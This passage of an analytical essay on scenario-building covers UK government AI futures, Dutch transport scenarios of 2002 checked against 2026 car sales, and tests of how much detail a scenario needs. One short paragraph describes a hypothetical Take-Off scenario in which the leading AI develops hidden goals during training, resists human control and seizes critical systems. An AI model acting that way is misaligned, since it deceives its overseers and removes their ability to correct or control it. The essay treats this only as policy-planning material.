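Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, though AI writes nearly all code and matches a competent assistant on well-defined tasks. In Slow Burn, developers run short of computing power and good data, and shares in AI companies fall. Employers give AI little autonomy, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses turn to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Many companies and countries compete to build the best systems. Firms in the most exposed sectors lay off junior staff and some managers. Criminals and hostile states use AI to run cyberattacks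 that last for weeks.

AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, laws, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work. New jobs appear, wages rise and unemployment stays steady. After dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards, though compliance is hard to confirm. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and most firms replace staff where they can. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Much of the profit goes abroad, which reduces British growth.

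In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. The United States and China are in an arms race and treat safety as secondary. The leading AI system developed hidden goals during training, resists human control, and already controls critical systems. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

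GO-Science added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It fills a gap because it is the only scenario in either set with a cooperation score above 3. It replaced "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a scenario about powerful open models. GO-Science merged that scenario into Take-Off because the two overlapped.

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios, and it still leaves out any UK policy response. Leaving out UK policy completely is hard. In Augmented Growth, the countries that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so the scenario already includes some British policy. A department that wanted to test whether Britain should join such an agreement would first have to remove Britain from it.

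Users can narrow the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and assumed that AI would be highly capable. These three scenarios suit its question of how the health service would use advanced AI, but the department cannot use them to identify which of its plans would waste money if progress slowed.

### When a consistency check removes the wrong future

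People judge consistency from what they have seen, but a transition can change the relationships they are judging. In the twenty years after 2002, for example, the British economy grew while energy demand fell, a combination that a panel in 2002 might reasonably have ruled out. Nearly all the old British energy scenarios failed to anticipate how far demand would fall.

Cross-impact balance also favours stable outcomes, because it keeps only combinations in which nothing pushes any factor to change. Such combinations are rare in the middle of a transition. With the harbour scores, the method rules out the combination of freight under sail, growing trade and many coaling stations. Yet in the 1870s steam was spreading fast while improved sailing ships kept much of the bulk trade. A board that built its coaling depot in 1860 would have had to repay its loans during those years.

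Random shocks to the scores are a partial remedy. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used them in scenarios for German energy with 15 factors of three states each, or more than 14 million combinations. One language model played all five members of the expert panel that supplied the scores, so the five may well share its blind spots. The shocks show which scenarios remain consistent if the scores are somewhat wrong, but they only vary the panel's original judgements. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method does not model abrupt breaks in the system, and they warn that a consistent combination does not guarantee a coherent story.

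Institutions have reasons to leave surprises out of their scenarios. *Global Discontinuity* (2023) describes a "continuity bias" in global scenarios and attributes it partly to computer models fitted to past data and partly to governments' need for consensus. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 explicitly left out surprises and disasters, and Bruggink rejected their axes because change in them was too gradual.

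Weimer-Jehle and colleagues warn that the scores reflect the experts' worldviews, which readers may not notice because the method is formal. A group's agreed score may reflect only a majority vote or the opinion of its most powerful member. When experts disagree, the adviser can run the analysis separately for each view. In the harbour example, this would show the board that the story of growing trade under sail depends on how strongly trade affects the choice of ship, which the experts dispute.

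Keeping a list of the discarded combinations, with the reason for each, also helps. Logically contradictory combinations can stay out for good. If a combination was discarded for an empirical reason, the adviser can ask what would have to change for it to become possible, and put it back if the answer is believable. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues suggest something similar for groups working on a vision of the future, in which people first describe the vision freely and then use the scores to identify the obstacles to it.

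The Augmented Growth scenario shows why such exceptions matter. In its notes on how the uncertainties affect one another, GO-Science says that higher capability tends to mean less security and less global cooperation. If the team had ruled out every combination that went against these tendencies, it might have lost this scenario, its most hopeful one. The scenario relies on an exception in the same notes, that poor security could push countries to cooperate.

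The team was less open to exceptions on adoption. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, because reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. It admits that this may not happen if access is tightly restricted or if laws, organisations and public attitudes get in the way, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. The 2023 set included such a future in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 for adoption. A department that planned to expand retraining as soon as AI became more capable would find little reason in the five scenarios to reconsider. It would have to write its own scenario with high capability and low adoption to see how it could end up retraining people who still had their jobs.

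## Writing two contrasting scenarios: Dutch transport from 2000 to 2050

A consistent combination of factors describes a situation but not the events that lead to it, which the scenario writer must add. In 2002, Elzen and colleagues did this for Dutch transport in two stories that both start from the congested roads of 2000. By 2050, most people in one story still drive their own cars, while in the other hardly anybody owns a car for long trips. The researchers used these differences to advise transport policymakers.

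### The policy problems

Since the 1960s, authorities had treated pollution from traffic as an engineering problem and congestion as a problem of behaviour. They made carmakers build cleaner vehicles and ran campaigns asking people to travel less or take public transport. Pollution per vehicle fell drastically, but the campaigns achieved very little. Many policymakers came to doubt that they could change how people travel and relied almost entirely on technology instead.

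Elzen and colleagues partly blame the failure on how governments made policy. Officials broke the problem into small pieces and overlooked how these affected one another. They also had no way to judge rival claims about new technologies. For instance, supporters called the electric car essential, while sceptics said it would always remain a technology of the future. Officials chose between taxes, rules and subsidies with little analysis, and the European Union, the national government and the cities each had their own policies.

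The researchers also doubted that improving the existing system would be enough. They cite a 1997 Dutch study, which estimated that optimising a system could double its environmental efficiency, while replacing it could multiply efficiency by ten over about 20 years.

### Building a story from past transitions

The writer of a sociotechnical scenario starts with the regime's problems and the niches where people are already trying alternatives. The writer then moves forward period by period, using patterns from past transitions to work out how pressure on the regime affects the niches, which niches grow or combine, and how the regime responds.

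Elzen and colleagues use two general patterns. In technical substitution, the regime stays stable until a new technology spreads widely. Other changes follow, and established producers may go out of business. In broad transformation, the regime loosens before anything has replaced it. People try many alternatives at once, a few find small markets at the edge of the regime, and some merge with each other or with parts of the old system. Eventually one or more take over, and the room for alternatives shrinks again. Elzen and colleagues give the example of road transport in the early twentieth century, when electric trams and bicycles helped to loosen a system based on horses. Steam, electric and petrol vehicles then competed until petrol vehicles became dominant.

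Within these long patterns, smaller mechanisms connect one event to the next:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing-ship effect | An established industry improves its product to resist a newcomer | Better sailing ships held off steam |
| Merging | Two options combine into a new one | Electric and petrol cars combine into the hybrid |
| Splitting | One option divides into two | Electric vehicles divide into rail and road versions |
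| Spreading | A niche moves to other places or sectors | Small electric cars spread from French cities to the rest of Europe |
| Building on one another | One niche provides the basis for the next | Self-service public transport grows out of electric cars |
| New habits | A small group of users changes its behaviour, and the group grows | Owners of small electric cars sell their large ones |

The researchers wrote one story for each general pattern, and the stories differ mainly in this respect. Geels and Schot (2007) later distinguished four patterns in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, so two stories based on two patterns leave out some known kinds of transition.

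Both stories are in the past tense, as if a historian were looking back from 2050. Elzen and colleagues chose this form so that readers would ask whether the events are plausible instead of objecting that something else might happen. The form works, but it also makes it easy to miss the places where the writers could have chosen differently.

### High Tech Individual Mobility

**2000–2010.** The government introduces a carbon tax on fuel, a charge per kilometre that depends on the car's emissions, rush-hour fees and paid motorway lanes. Traffic and congestion grow anyway. French cities encourage small electric cars to protect their medieval centres. Wealthy residents buy them first, then prices fall and other carmakers follow. Hybrids break through because of a dispute in California, which requires carmakers to sell a certain number of zero-emission vehicles and lets hybrids count for some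 of them. Carmakers try to renegotiate the rule in 2004, but give in when the state threatens huge penalties. By 2010 a hybrid goes twice as far as an ordinary car on the same amount of fuel, and costs less over its lifetime.

**2010–2020.** Cities raise parking charges and create zones for electric driving only. Many households buy a small electric car as a second or third vehicle, and by 2020 these make up more than 10% of all vehicles. Most people still prefer a conventional car because it is sportier, but they drive it less. Carbon dioxide emissions from passenger transport fall by about 20%. Public transport in cities is now cheaper than driving and usually faster, but its share of travel hardly changes because people like the privacy of their own car.

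**2020–2035.** The government plans to double fuel prices within a decade, and hybrids become the majority. Carmakers start selling hybrids that run on methane. Fuel suppliers protest at having to stock so many fuels, and agree with carmakers and the government to phase out liquid ones. Fuel-cell cars, which make electricity on board from hydrogen, take 10% of the market as long-distance vehicles. By 2035 emissions are half the 2000 level, but some roads are congested almost around the clock.

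**2035–2050.** Drivers are paying enormous sums in taxes and fees. The computer industry, which is in a slump, gets the car lobby to demand that the government spend some of this money on automatic vehicle guidance, in which cars drive themselves on specially equipped lanes. The first such lanes open around 2040. By the late 2040s, about half of the motorway network has them and 25% of the traffic there uses them. Growth then stops because the ordinary lanes are less crowded and few private drivers want to pay extra. Emissions end up at least 80% below the 2000 level. City congestion is about as bad as in 2000, except in zones that restrict cars.

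### Customised Mobility

**2000–2010.** As in the other story, the government introduces road pricing and raises fuel taxes. These measures persuade carmakers that hybrids will sell, and some begin to market them seriously in 2008. City governments are more active this time. They restrict cars, raise the cost of parking and improve public transport, and by 2010 many people in the major cities have switched to it for trips within town. Several cities also offer small self-service electric cars to train passengers. More and more people notice that they want right of way when they travel but less traffic where they live.

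**2010–2020.** Hybrids overtake conventional cars in sales, and most new buses run on fuel cells. Cities across Europe try out shared electric cars, on-demand vans, shuttles to hospitals and car-free zones, and learn from one another's results. These trials lead to a common design called the City Transfer System, or Citrans. Large stations connect long-distance travel with city transport, and smaller neighbourhood centres connect city transport with people's final destinations. By 2020, no city has built much more than parts of it. The car is still the main means of transport almost everywhere, but most city residents no longer choose it automatically.

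**2020–2035.** Owning a conventional car makes little financial sense for people who drive 10,000 kilometres a year or less. Some sell theirs, keep a small electric car for local trips and rent a larger one at a transfer station when they need it. Their neighbours find this a bit strange at first. Television programmes about the most successful cities help persuade others. Private cars still account for most of the distance people travel, but their share is shrinking.

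**2035–2050.** Cities throughout Europe build their own versions of Citrans and discourage private cars with bans, fees and taxes. Car ownership falls rapidly. Many people keep a small electric car, but few own a car for longer trips. By 2050 almost all new cars run on hydrogen or methane, and net emissions are close to zero, though it takes until about 2060 for most of the old liquid-fuelled hybrids to leave the roads.

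### Where the stories separate

In 2010, the cars on the road look much the same in both scenarios. Both have road pricing and small markets for city electric cars and hybrids. The private car still dominates both in 2020. Elzen and colleagues trace the later split to the cities' early experiments. In Customised Mobility, cities have developed alternatives and shown them to the public by the time driving becomes very expensive. In High Tech Individual Mobility, most drivers feel they have no alternative, so they pay the higher charges and industry develops cleaner cars for them.

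This contrast is useful to a policymaker because it identifies a small step a city could take early on. The European research project behind the British electricity scenarios later built its stories around such "branching points". According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the project examined where a system has to depart from business as usual, whether there is momentum for that change, and whether policy can increase it.

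But the experiments do not explain the whole split. In both stories, public transport in cities becomes faster and cheaper than driving, but people stay in their cars in High Tech Individual Mobility, while many in Customised Mobility switch before most of the experiments have begun. Road pricing also works better in Customised Mobility, where motorway congestion has fallen by 2010, than in the other story, where it only spreads the peaks. So a sceptic could say that people give up their cars because the writers made them more willing to, and that the experiments contribute less than Elzen and colleagues suggest. Elzen and colleagues could reply that trying a new service changes what people want. The story does include people who rent an unfamiliar car and like it, but the willingness to switch in 2010 still comes from the writers.

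An older set of Dutch scenarios, from the environmental assessment agency PBL, separates these influences better. It has three routes to sustainable transport by 2030: one changes only technology, another changes only how people travel, and a third combines them. A reader can compare the three to see what each kind of change contributes. In Elzen and colleagues' pair, both scenarios change the technology, and Customised Mobility both changes behaviour and uses cleaner cars, so a reader cannot tell how much of the extra cut in emissions comes from people driving less. The pair does describe the order in which things happen.

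### Tracing the advice back to the stories

Some of the researchers' recommendations follow from events in both stories, while others depend on only one or on a comparison of the two:

| Advice | High Tech Individual Mobility | Customised Mobility | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise fuel taxes, road charges and parking fees | They lead mainly to cleaner cars | They also reduce car use, once good alternatives exist | Both |
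| Bring hybrids to market now | California forces carmakers to sell them | High fuel prices persuade carmakers | Both |
| Encourage biofuels | They help to cut emissions from hybrids | They also supply hydrogen | Both |
| Try out small electric cars in cities | They start as second cars, and some owners later sell their main car | The same happens, and cities also offer them for short-term rent | Both, but more strongly the second |
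| Make fuel-cell buses part of wider experiments | They replace ordinary buses | They help to launch Citrans | Mainly Customised Mobility |
| Develop transfer points and car-sharing | Neither plays a significant part | They are central | Customised Mobility only |
| Do not rely on automatic vehicle guidance | It comes after decades of worsening congestion | Nobody needs it | The contrast between the stories |

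Comparing two scenarios can help even when they agree on the outcome. Hybrids succeed in both, but for different reasons, which gives a government two ways to act. Elzen and colleagues thought that forcing carmakers did not suit European political culture, and recommended that governments instead convince them by making clear that fuel would become more expensive. They also warned against waiting for fuel-cell cars, as many carmakers wanted, because conventional cars would then dominate for another ten or twenty years.

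Their advice on timing comes from the difference between the stories. They recommend experimenting widely first, then applying the full pressure of taxes and charges once some of the new options have proved their value. This answers the complaint that governments choose their instruments without much analysis. However, Customised Mobility follows the advice only loosely, since road pricing is common soon after 2005, long before any city has a working transfer system. Elzen and colleagues also argue that pressure on the regime creates room for experiments in the first place. The two scenarios don't make clear how much pressure a government should apply before the alternatives are ready.

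The paper also contains a mistake about automatic vehicle guidance. The introduction to the detailed advice gives it a prominent role in the second scenario, Customised Mobility, but the guided lanes are in High Tech Individual Mobility, where the later paragraph on the subject also puts them. The mistake makes guidance look like part of the route that the researchers prefer, when they advise against betting on it. The text is a conference draft, and Elzen and colleagues published it as a book chapter in 2004.

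Elzen and colleagues argue that guidance needs enormous investment, which politicians will approve only when congestion has become much worse. Customised Mobility removes much of the motorway congestion without guidance. That makes guidance look risky, but the comparison is uneven, because guidance comes late in one story while Citrans succeeds in the other. Neither story includes a city that spends twenty years building transfer stations that few people use. This was a real possibility, since planners in 2002 were already sceptical after many earlier attempts. Elzen and colleagues answer that those stations were isolated projects, whereas Citrans combines stations with parking charges, car-sharing and restrictions on cars. This explanation is reasonable, but the story is not evidence for it.

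### What happened to the car market

In November 2026, fully electric cars made up 57.6% of new cars in the Netherlands, hybrids 36.3% and petrol cars 5.5% (Nieuws.nl, *Verkoop nieuwe auto's omhoog, elektrisch marktaandeel stijgt*, 2026). Over the first eleven months of the year, the fully electric share was 44.4%, up from 36.8% a year earlier. The change is slower across the European Union, where battery cars made up 23.4% of sales from January to October and hybrids 36% (The Brussels Times, *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months*, 2026). But in October, battery cars there outsold petrol and diesel cars combined, by about 280,000 to 210,000 (Nedelea, *EVs Outsold Gas And Diesel Cars Combined In The EU In October*, 2026).

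In both stories, hybrids that use half as much fuel as an ordinary car are the main type of car by about now. The figures for hybrids seem to match this, but they are hard to compare with the stories because the European category, as Nedelea notes, includes mild hybrids, in which a small electric motor only assists the engine.

Neither story has a mass market for long-range battery cars. People use battery cars around town and make longer trips in vehicles that run on petrol, methane or hydrogen. This was understandable in 2002, when most electric car projects used converted petrol cars with heavy batteries and a range of 100 kilometres or less. The most registered new car in the Netherlands in November 2026 was the Tesla Model Y, a family car. The fuel types in the Dutch figures add up to 99.9% of sales, and hydrogen is not listed separately.

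So the stories differ strongly in who acts, how people travel and who owns the cars, but they share an assumption about batteries, much as the two Randstad 2040 scenarios shared one about economic growth. The researchers had identified this uncertainty at the start, when they described the dispute over whether electric cars would ever succeed. Yet in both stories the sceptics turn out to be right about every car larger than a small city car. A third story, in which better batteries made the electric car a full replacement for the petrol car, would have tested that view.

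The 2002 pair should not be marked down simply for getting the winning technology wrong, but it is hard to call policy advice robust when nobody has checked it against such an important development. Hofman and Elzen (2010), in *Exploring system innovation in the electricity system through sociotechnical scenarios*, argue that such scenarios can help to design more robust policies. Other researchers soon took up the question. Van Bree (2009), in *H2 or e-?*, wrote two scenarios about hydrogen as a car fuel, one with tighter emission rules and the other with rising, volatile fuel prices. Van Bree, Verbong and Kramer (2010), in *A multi-level perspective on the introduction of hydrogen and battery-electric vehicles*, considered the two technologies together.

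The sales figures are not enough to determine which of the two stories is closer to the truth in other respects. Dutch buyers registered 332,579 new cars in the first eleven months of 2026, only 2% fewer than a year earlier, so there is no sign of people giving up cars. But in Customised Mobility, car ownership does not fall rapidly until after 2035. Sales are also a poor guide to how far people drive, how many older cars are still on the road or how much carbon dioxide cars emit.

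### Which advice survives

An adviser can check the recommendations by adding an affordable, long-range battery car to both stories and tracing what changes. Charges based on emissions still work, because they favour any clean car, including one that nobody foresaw. Their revenue is less secure. In Customised Mobility, fossil fuel taxes help to pay for the cities' experiments, and that income shrinks as drivers switch to electricity. A charge per kilometre would then matter more than in the original story.

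The warning against waiting for hydrogen cars also holds up, although battery cars have filled much of the role the researchers expected hybrids to fill. The case for supporting biofuels and methane looks weaker. A government that had helped to replace liquid fuels with gas, as in High Tech Individual Mobility, would now have a network of filling stations for cars that few people buy.

In both scenarios, some people buy a small electric car because it can enter restricted zones and is cheap to park, and later find that they no longer need their large car. A family-sized battery car can enter the same electric-only zones and may qualify for the same cheap parking, so its owner has less reason to buy a small car and then give up the larger one. Trials of small electric cars could still have taught cities about charging and shared use, but would have been less likely to start the move away from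 car ownership.

Transfer points and car-sharing still make sense as a response to congestion, since an electric car takes up as much road as a petrol car. But cities would have to promote them differently. Customised Mobility relies partly on zero-emission zones and lower charges for clean vehicles to get people out of conventional cars. Once most cars are electric, these measures barely reduce traffic, so a city that wants fewer cars has to charge all of them for road space and parking.

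## How much detail a scenario needs compared with real history

Elzen and colleagues wrote full versions of the Dutch transport scenarios, about 25 pages each, and cut them to between five and six pages for their conference paper. The long versions explain in much more detail how one development leads to another. The researchers thought the short versions were enough to support their main argument, but the limited space made them wary of strong claims about which technologies a government should support.

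Even 25 pages is very little space to describe fifty years of transport in a whole country. A scenario writer has to leave out nearly everything a historian would find in the archives, and some omissions do more harm than others.

### What real transitions contain

The table compares two past transitions, from sail to steam and from horses to cars, with the short versions of the transport scenarios.

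| | In the real transitions | In the transport scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Failed options | Steam and electric cars competed with petrol cars and lost | Nearly every new technology finds a market by 2050 |
| Accidents | Famine in Ireland and gold in California sent emigrants to the steamship lines | The computer industry has a slump, but there is no war, financial crisis or pandemic |
| Local variation | Steamboats paid on the Hudson River, where winds were poor and firewood was cheap, long before they carried freight across oceans | French cities with medieval centres adopt small electric cars first, and a sentence or two mentions that trials elsewhere had mixed results |
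| Actors | Shipowners, brokers, engineers, insurers, governments and emigrants all had their own aims | "Carmakers" and "cities" mostly act as groups, and no company has a name |

The missing failures matter most for policy. A government that reads only about technologies that succeed has no reason to set money aside for those that fail, or to plan how to stop supporting them. Failed options can also come back, as the electric car has. The transport scenarios are written in the past tense, like real histories, but real histories are also full of things that nearly happened, and a scenario could include a few.

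Chance events are easier to leave out of a scenario. Gharde and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly low British energy demand of 2022 partly to greater energy efficiency, and partly to slower economic growth, factories moving abroad and events such as Covid-19. A scenario written in 2005 didn't need to include a pandemic to help people prepare for low demand. The one scenario that came close, "Red", didn't include one. But the cause matters for what to do next, because demand that fell during a pandemic may recover afterwards, while home insulation continues to reduce it.

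Leaving out people who can resist a change is riskier, because the scenario may show the change happening too fast. In the scenarios that the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, wrote in the early 2000s, electricity supplied at least 55% of household energy by 2022. The real share rose from 22% in 2002 to only 24% in 2022, and gas remained the largest source. Gharde and colleagues do not say exactly why, but a researcher on climate governance at their workshop described a general pattern in which new technologies spread faster than expected while established companies hold on longer because of their institutional power.

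Scenario writers also often leave out the years between the start and end of a scenario. To compare the old scenarios with 2022, Gharde and colleagues had to draw a straight line from each one's starting year to its description of 2050. Real transitions seldom follow straight lines. Geels and colleagues point to the uneven course of British electricity since 1980, including a 55% fall in its carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016. The finding that only one scenario came close to actual demand is therefore approximate, because some of the others might have had demand falling early and then levelling off. Anyone who wants to check a scenario against events, or act on it before 2050, needs it to describe a few of the years in between.

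### Keeping the causes

A scenario can leave out most of the events in a real transition, but it has to keep the causes that make it turn out differently from the other scenarios in the set. In the transport pair, the most important cause is the cities' early trials of alternatives to the car. Without these trials, nobody could explain why Customised Mobility ends with far fewer private cars.

Hofman and Elzen, quoted by Geels and colleagues, want a scenario in which the path "does not come out of the blue". They expect attitudes and behaviour to change during the story in response to earlier events. If the writer says only that "the public came to accept wind farms", the scenario leaves out the part a minister could influence. If the writer adds that people accepted them after receiving a share of the revenue, the minister could try revenue sharing.

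However, a story about people gives the writer a lot of freedom. Geels and colleagues acknowledge that such stories have so many variables that anything can happen in them. The early writers limited this freedom with theory, using patterns from past transitions. Later ones also used computer models, which can show, for example, that a plan does not produce enough electricity. Theory and models make it harder to include an event for no reason, but they don't determine how many events to include.

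### What hindcasts show about models

Most of the detail in computer models is technical. A model may rely on thousands of assumptions about the cost and performance of power stations, fuels and vehicles. Many models then calculate the cheapest system that meets demand, as if a single planner with perfect knowledge of the future were choosing everything.

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) tested that last assumption with a hindcast, which runs a model over a past period and compares the results with what happened. The model covered British electricity from 1990 to 2014. It used historical demand and, as far as possible, historical costs, so wrong guesses about these could explain little of the difference between its results and the real transition.

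She first had the model find the cheapest way to supply the electricity. She then set a cost limit somewhat above that minimum and had the model generate 500 other ways to supply the same electricity within it, which gave 501 scenarios. She ran this procedure 500 times with different values for costs, demand and some features of the technologies, producing 250,500 scenarios in total.

Over 24 years, the real transition cost between 9% and 23% more than the cheapest scenario, depending on the assumptions. A small difference in cost can allow a very different mix of power stations. An earlier paper, *Does cost optimisation approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2014), applied this idea to the years from 2010 to 2050. Allowing costs to rise by up to 17% gave significantly different paths for the technologies. A model that reports only the cheapest path leaves out these alternatives,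 however precisely it describes that path.

The figures have some weaknesses. Trutnevyte found hardly any historical data on the cost of running and maintaining power stations, so she used assumptions from studies published in the 2000s. She also left climate policy out of the model, and some of the extra cost may have paid for things people wanted besides cheap electricity. People she and her colleagues interviewed in Switzerland said they would accept costs up to 30% higher for goals such as a cleaner environment or energy independence, though what people say they will pay can differ from what they actually pay.

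The hindcast tested cost minimisation, not how much detail a scenario should have, but it does show that accurate technical detail cannot make up for a wrong assumption about how people choose. Trutnevyte's model was deliberately simple, with no map of the grid and only three levels of electricity demand, which kept the computing time low enough to run it many thousands of times. For an adviser who wants to know how far the future could differ from the cheapest plan, those runs are more useful than the extra detail would have been.

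### The case for keeping scenarios short

Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, summarises a well-known 2007 account of scenarios by Parson and colleagues. One requirement is that a scenario be schematic, meaning that it includes the essential details but not so many that they distract from the larger pattern. Too much detail could lead a transport minister to spend the meeting arguing about whether carmakers would really give in to California in 2004 instead of discussing what cities should do about parking.

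There is also a mathematical reason. Every event added to a story is one more thing that has to happen for the whole story to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11%. The steps in a good scenario aren't independent, since each is supposed to make the next more likely. Suppose the first step has an 80% chance, and each of the other nine has a 95% chance once the previous steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is then $0.8 \times 0.95^9$, or about 50%. So strong causal links help a lot. But a story can never be more likely than its least likely step, and adding a detail can never make it more likely.

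People tend to judge a scenario as more likely when it has more detail. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher estimates, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

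Scenarios can lead readers to make the same mistake. According to Lempert, Morgan and Keith argued in 2008 that a narrative can make a future nobody had considered seem more likely than it is. Leaving probabilities out of scenarios doesn't prevent this, because readers supply their own. The IPCC gave no probabilities for its emissions scenarios of 2000, but many users worked some out anyway, for instance by counting how many scenarios had a given outcome or by treating them all as equally likely.

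An unlikely scenario can still be a good one. The exact history of steamships, with its mail contracts, compass problem and gold rushes, would have seemed extremely unlikely to anyone in 1800. Extra detail is a problem because it makes a scenario represent fewer futures. "Steam carries most freight by 1885" covers thousands of possible histories, and a harbour board that prepares for it is prepared for all of them. Adding "because the navy sells forty surplus engines in 1871" leaves very few of those histories. Lempert makes this point about climate scenarios. Local users often want more detail to make the scenarios relevant to their own area, but that detail makes the scenarios less representative of the full range of futures.

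Long scenarios may also leave less room for surprises. Every detail must fit all the others, and the easiest way to resolve a contradiction is to delete the strangest event. Lempert cites a survey of 22 scenario studies, and none of those that used simulation models considered surprises.

### The case for writing out the details

The best argument for detail is that problems in a vague plan can be easy to miss. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how advanced AI might develop. Its paper *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing any policy proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each country or company has already done whatever best serves its interests. If nobody can write such a story, the proposal is probably flawed.

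The group says that working out the details changed one of its own plans. In its story about how the US government should act as AI becomes much more capable, it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Once the writers had to say how the agreement worked, they saw a problem that a summary would have hidden. Each country would need a way to check that the other had really stopped, and much of the technology for this did not exist. So they went back to an earlier point in the story and added an urgent programme to develop it, which then became one of their policy priorities.

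Another of the group's examples, a proposal to make AI companies legally liable for the harm their systems cause, shows that the result depends on which story the writer chooses. In a story like *AI 2027*, a leading company must decide whether to keep using a system it does not trust while a rival is two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects the decision. But the group concedes that liability might work well in a story about criminals misusing AI, where courts still function and companies have time to respond. It also accepts that a policy can be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem. A single story is therefore a poor reason to reject a proposal, though it can show what the proposal does not cover.

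Detail also helps readers find out whether they agree. Lempert describes a government scenario exercise in which the participants split into three groups with contradictory interpretations of the scenario axes and ended up publishing separate reports. Until then, they could all have believed they were discussing the same futures.

The old British energy scenarios also left carbon capture vague. At Gharde and colleagues' 2026 workshop, a modeller called the technology mature, because oil companies had used it for years and it was "basically just pipes and compressors". A climate policy researcher considered it mainly a way to delay regulation, and pointed out that by 2024 it captured only 0.03% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. A specialist in the technology said the term covers many very different things. All three could have read "coal plants capture their carbon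 by 2022" in a scenario and pictured something different. If the scenarios had specified who would pay for the pipes and where the gas would go, the disagreement might have emerged twenty years earlier.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of detailed scenarios. Readers can't tell from a story which events its writers are sure of, or which ones the argument depends on, and writing "then, with 38% probability" before an event is awkward. Writers can become more confident in a story just because they have spent so long on it, even if they skipped the parts that confused them. A busy official may not have time to read it. The group suggests footnotes, supplementary material and a short list of the main ideas to address some of these problems. It also thinks a one-page scenario is better than none.

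### A removal test

The two cases apply at different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to. The writer needs the details to find out whether a plan works, while the reader needs only those that affect the advice. The writer can identify these by removing one detail at a time and checking whether any recommendation, or any difference between the scenarios, changes. If neither changes, the detail can be left out.

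The invented harbour board of 1860 can serve as an example again. Suppose its adviser has written this scenario:

> In 1864 a Scottish engineer and former watchmaker builds an engine that burns half as much coal. Steamers can now carry freight on long routes at a profit. Their owners sign ten-year contracts with ports that have coal. A rival harbour opens a coaling depot in 1866. That winter a storm wrecks four sailing ships near the coast. By 1880 steamers carry most of the freight.

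In the other scenario, nobody builds a better engine and large sailing ships keep carrying the freight. The adviser recommends that the board build deeper docks now, buy land for a depot, and start building it as soon as a better engine goes on sale.

| Detail removed | What changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The engine burns half as much coal | The scenarios no longer have different causes, and the board does not know when to start building | Keep |
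| The engineer used to make watches | Nothing | Cut |
| Owners sign ten-year contracts | The board could wait until steamers are common and still win their business | Keep |
| A rival harbour opens a depot | The board has less reason to hurry | Keep |
| A storm wrecks four sailing ships | Nothing, unless the board is also considering a breakwater | Cut for now |

The adviser can also make a detail vaguer instead of removing it. Changing the date when the rival opens its depot from "1866" to "within a few years" lets the scenario cover many more futures. The advice stays the same, because the board only needs to know that the rival could open its depot before the board's own is ready.

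The storm example shows that the result of the test depends on the decision, so different readers may need different details. The adviser should therefore keep the long version and repeat the test when the question changes.

The test can go wrong when either of two details would be enough to explain the outcome. Suppose the price of coal also falls by half in the story, and either cheap coal or the new engine would make steam freight profitable on its own. Each detail then seems unnecessary when the adviser removes it alone, but with both removed, nothing explains why steam takes over. The adviser should therefore cut one detail, then test the remaining ones against the shortened story.

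The test also only protects details that support advice somebody has already thought of. Before the AI Futures Project wrote its story, the programme to verify a pause was not on its list of priorities, so a sentence about how the two countries would inspect each other might have seemed unnecessary. It's therefore better to write a long version first and cut it afterwards.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did something close to this in its 2025 scenarios for advanced AI. It started with nine yes-or-no factors, which make 512 combinations. After discarding those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, it grouped the rest into broad stories, one of them about rivalry between the United States and China. It then wrote a separate scenario for a change in another factor, such as whether anyone could download powerful AI models, only if the change would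 make a real difference to the decisions policymakers faced in that story. This reduced the set to ten initial stories. The centre admits that it lost some nuances in doing so.

The centre also added detail where a decision depended on it. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Outside experts suggested that it might lead to a long standoff, with countries acting more cautiously. The two endings call for different policies, so the centre wrote both. It deliberately left out most effects on particular sectors, which suits a reader concerned with international agreements. A health ministry would have to add some of them back.

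Where a scenario had no powerful downloadable models, the centre also explained why, and other writers could do the same for technologies missing from their scenarios. Real transitions are full of failed options, and a brief explanation keeps some of them in the story. In the transport scenarios, one sentence on why batteries never became good enough for long trips would have shown readers an assumption that both stories shared.

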